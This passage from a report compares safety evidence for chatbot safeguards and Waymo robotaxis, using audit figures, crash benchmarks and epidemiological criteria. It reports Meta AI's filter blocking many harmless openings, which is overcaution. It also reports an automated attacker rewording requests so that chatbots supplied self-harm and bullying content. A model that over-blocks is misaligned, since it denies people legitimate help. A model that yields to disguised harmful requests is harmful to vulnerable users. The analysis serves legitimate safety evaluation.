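The apparent benefit of the safeguards in ChatGPT's app is confounded by a difference in models. The app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the researchers reached through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so Steel and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. Their policy memo reports a fortyfold gap between products, apparently by comparing Gemini's app with Claude's API. The widest gap between the apps alone is about thirteenfold.

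Meta AI had a low figure, but its filter blocked 87% of conversations, often at a harmless opening message. The filter may therefore also turn away many people with legitimate questions, which the audit did not measure.

Google released a new version of Gemini during the audit, and the researchers repeated 60 attacks on it with the same attacker, judge and targets. The overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks about self-harm fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while those about bullying rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. Because only the model differed, this is much better evidence about the cause of the change than a comparison of real traffic in two different months. The numbers are small, though, and all six bullying attacks seem to have pursued a single target in two languages, so the rise may apply to one kind of request rather than to bullying in general.

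The audit also shows why a crisis message is a poor measure of safety. In 49 of 84 conversations about self-harm, the chatbot offered a crisis line or similar help, and in 3 of those 49 (6%) it went on to provide the harmful content in full. It provided that content in 37% of the conversations without such an offer. This difference doesn't show that the offers prevented anything, because Claude both refused nearly everything and offered help nearly every time, which would produce the same pattern even if the offers had no effect.

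### Waymo and its human benchmark

Waymo's driverless taxis are a better-documented case, because crashes result in injuries, police reports and insurance claims. The company also publishes its mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
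|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

A count of three is compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. If the benchmark is right, which is the main point of dispute, the reduction in serious crashes is therefore between about 85% and 99%.

Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes falls only from 82% to about 74%.

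In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They read each incident report and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). The weak end of that interval has an E-value of 4.4, compared with 2.9 for Donnell and colleagues' study of HIV treatment. The Waymo study recorded no deaths, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so there was a 33% chance of seeing none even at the human rate.

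Results for single cities depend more on the benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and use different comparison areas. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which have higher crash rates. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. Even against the Phoenix benchmark, its cars in San Francisco would have had 66% fewer injury crashes.

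Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than those for the newest human-driven cars and 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody has a good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

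Professional drivers might also be safer than average. Miller (2026) quotes and rejects a finding from an Impact NYC report that Waymo has a "significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or fatality" than New York's for-hire fleet. By Waymo's count, its cars have one such crash every 90 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about every 45 million miles. If Impact NYC defined serious crashes as Waymo does, its finding would mean that New York's for-hire drivers have serious crashes less than half as often as the drivers in the IIHS study have fatal ones. Impact NYC probably counted crashes differently.

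Rear-end collisions are close to a negative control for the car in front. Its driver has usually done little to cause the crash, so a safer driver should not avoid many of these collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from quieter roads or differences in reporting. If such differences explained the whole 40% and affected every type of crash equally, the real reduction in crashes would be about 47% instead of 68%.

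However, Waymo's cars very rarely hit the car in front. In the IIHS data they did so twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used the ratio of these two kinds of collision to compare driverless cars with human drivers without mileage data. The ratio is 1 for human drivers, since every such crash has one car in front and one behind. For driverless cars it was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Abrupt braking could make driverless cars look safer by causing more collisions from behind, which would lower the ratio, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

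Empty cars make the injury figures harder to compare because they have no occupants who could be injured. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. They also add miles without transporting anyone. If half of Waymo's miles were also empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger would be only 37% below the human rate per mile.

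Several independent methods thus show that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they now operate, but the exact percentage depends on choices on which reasonable people differ. Outsiders can check those choices only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Other robotaxi companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging safety claims. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of recorded incidents with self-driving cars stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile declined, although neither trend was statistically significant. Chatbot companies have the opposite problem, because they have precise counts of conversations but few counts of harm.

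### The response to distress, by Hill's viewpoints

Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints can help sort the evidence on whether OpenAI's changed response to users in distress reduces self-harm, which is a separate question from whether it improves replies.

| Viewpoint | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 65% fewer undesired replies about suicide, but no estimate for self-harm | Untested |
| Consistency | Three methods found better replies, but none measured harm | Untested |
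| Specificity | Self-harm has many causes, and OpenAI changed several things at once | Unmet |
| Temporality | The update came before the better replies, but there are no harm rates for the same period | Met for replies only |
| Biological gradient | No comparison of users who received more or fewer of the new replies | Untested |
| Plausibility | A calm reply or a crisis line could help someone through a dangerous hour | Met |
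| Coherence | Nothing known about suicide contradicts it | Met |
| Experiment | No trial or natural experiment with self-harm as the outcome | Untested |
| Analogy | Human crisis lines offer similar help | Met |

Plausibility, coherence and analogy are weak evidence that a mitigation works, because the heart drugs that killed patients in the CAST trial would have met all three criteria. Harm is also plausible here, since a user who gets a scripted reply may feel dismissed and stop talking.

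Specificity matters little, because smoking causes lung cancer even though it also causes many other diseases and lung cancer has other causes. The missing evidence on strength and experiment matters much more. Even if researchers found a gradient, it would be hard to interpret because distress triggers the messages. Comparing cases just above and just below a detector's cut-off would be more useful.

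The Swiss Commission's studies were small, but they did count infections. The published evidence on the response to distress stops at a surrogate.

### Why a result may not last or spread

**New models.** By May 2026 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI had added short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases increased by 39% on the new model in internal tests. It gives no starting level, so the rise could be from 30% to 42% or from 60% to 83%. The figure also doesn't show whether the gains of October 2025 had lasted. Gemini's new version shows that a release can improve one safeguard and weaken another while the average stays the same.

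People who want to misuse a chatbot learn how to get round its filter. The McGill attacker did this automatically by rewording its requests as the conversation went on. Repeated attempts at the same target gave different results in 27% of the test conditions, so an attempt that fails once may work if repeated. HIV also adapts, by becoming resistant to drugs, but the viral load then rises and the doctor can see that treatment has failed. When misusers learn to disguise their requests, a filter blocks fewer of them, and the company may mistake the drop for success. Waymo's crash record is less exposed to this problem because other drivers are not usually trying to hit its cars.

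**Displacement.** Blocked users may move to another product, and the differences in attack success rates between products make that attractive. Suppose everyone whose attack failed on Meta AI's app repeated it on Gemini's, and the two results were independent. Then 69% would eventually succeed (5% on Meta AI's app, plus 67% of the remaining 95% on Gemini's), slightly more than the 67% if they had all started with Gemini's.

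Displacement can also bias a study that compares places. If people in a state with strict rules disguise their location to appear to be in a state without such rules, recorded misuse falls in the first state and rises in the second. A difference-in-differences estimate would then count each move twice.

People may take more risks once they feel protected, which is called risk compensation. Some participants in *Safety Nudges* treated the message "No issues detected" as confirmation that a reply was accurate, though it meant only that the extension had found none of the problems on its list. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the week with warnings. Companies can react in the same way, for example by releasing a more capable model because they trust its filter.

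How much this matters depends on how well the safeguard works. If it removes a share *e* of the harm from each exposure, people can increase their exposure by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) before the benefit disappears.

| Measure | Reduction in harm per exposure | Increase in exposure that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Early HIV treatment | 96% | 25 times |
| Waymo, crashes in the IIHS study | 68% | 3.1 times |
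| ChatGPT's new replies, if harm fell as much as undesired replies about suicide | 65% | 2.9 times |
| A filter that stops one misuse in five | 20% | 1.25 times |

Sex without condoms became more common among Swiss patients after 2008, but treatment worked so well that this could not plausibly have cancelled its benefit. Riskier behaviour could much more easily cancel the benefit of most AI safeguards. Teoh and colleagues raise the same concern about robotaxis, whose benefit would shrink or even reverse if they added enough traffic. A weak filter could lose its whole benefit if the company's confidence in it increased risky use by a quarter.
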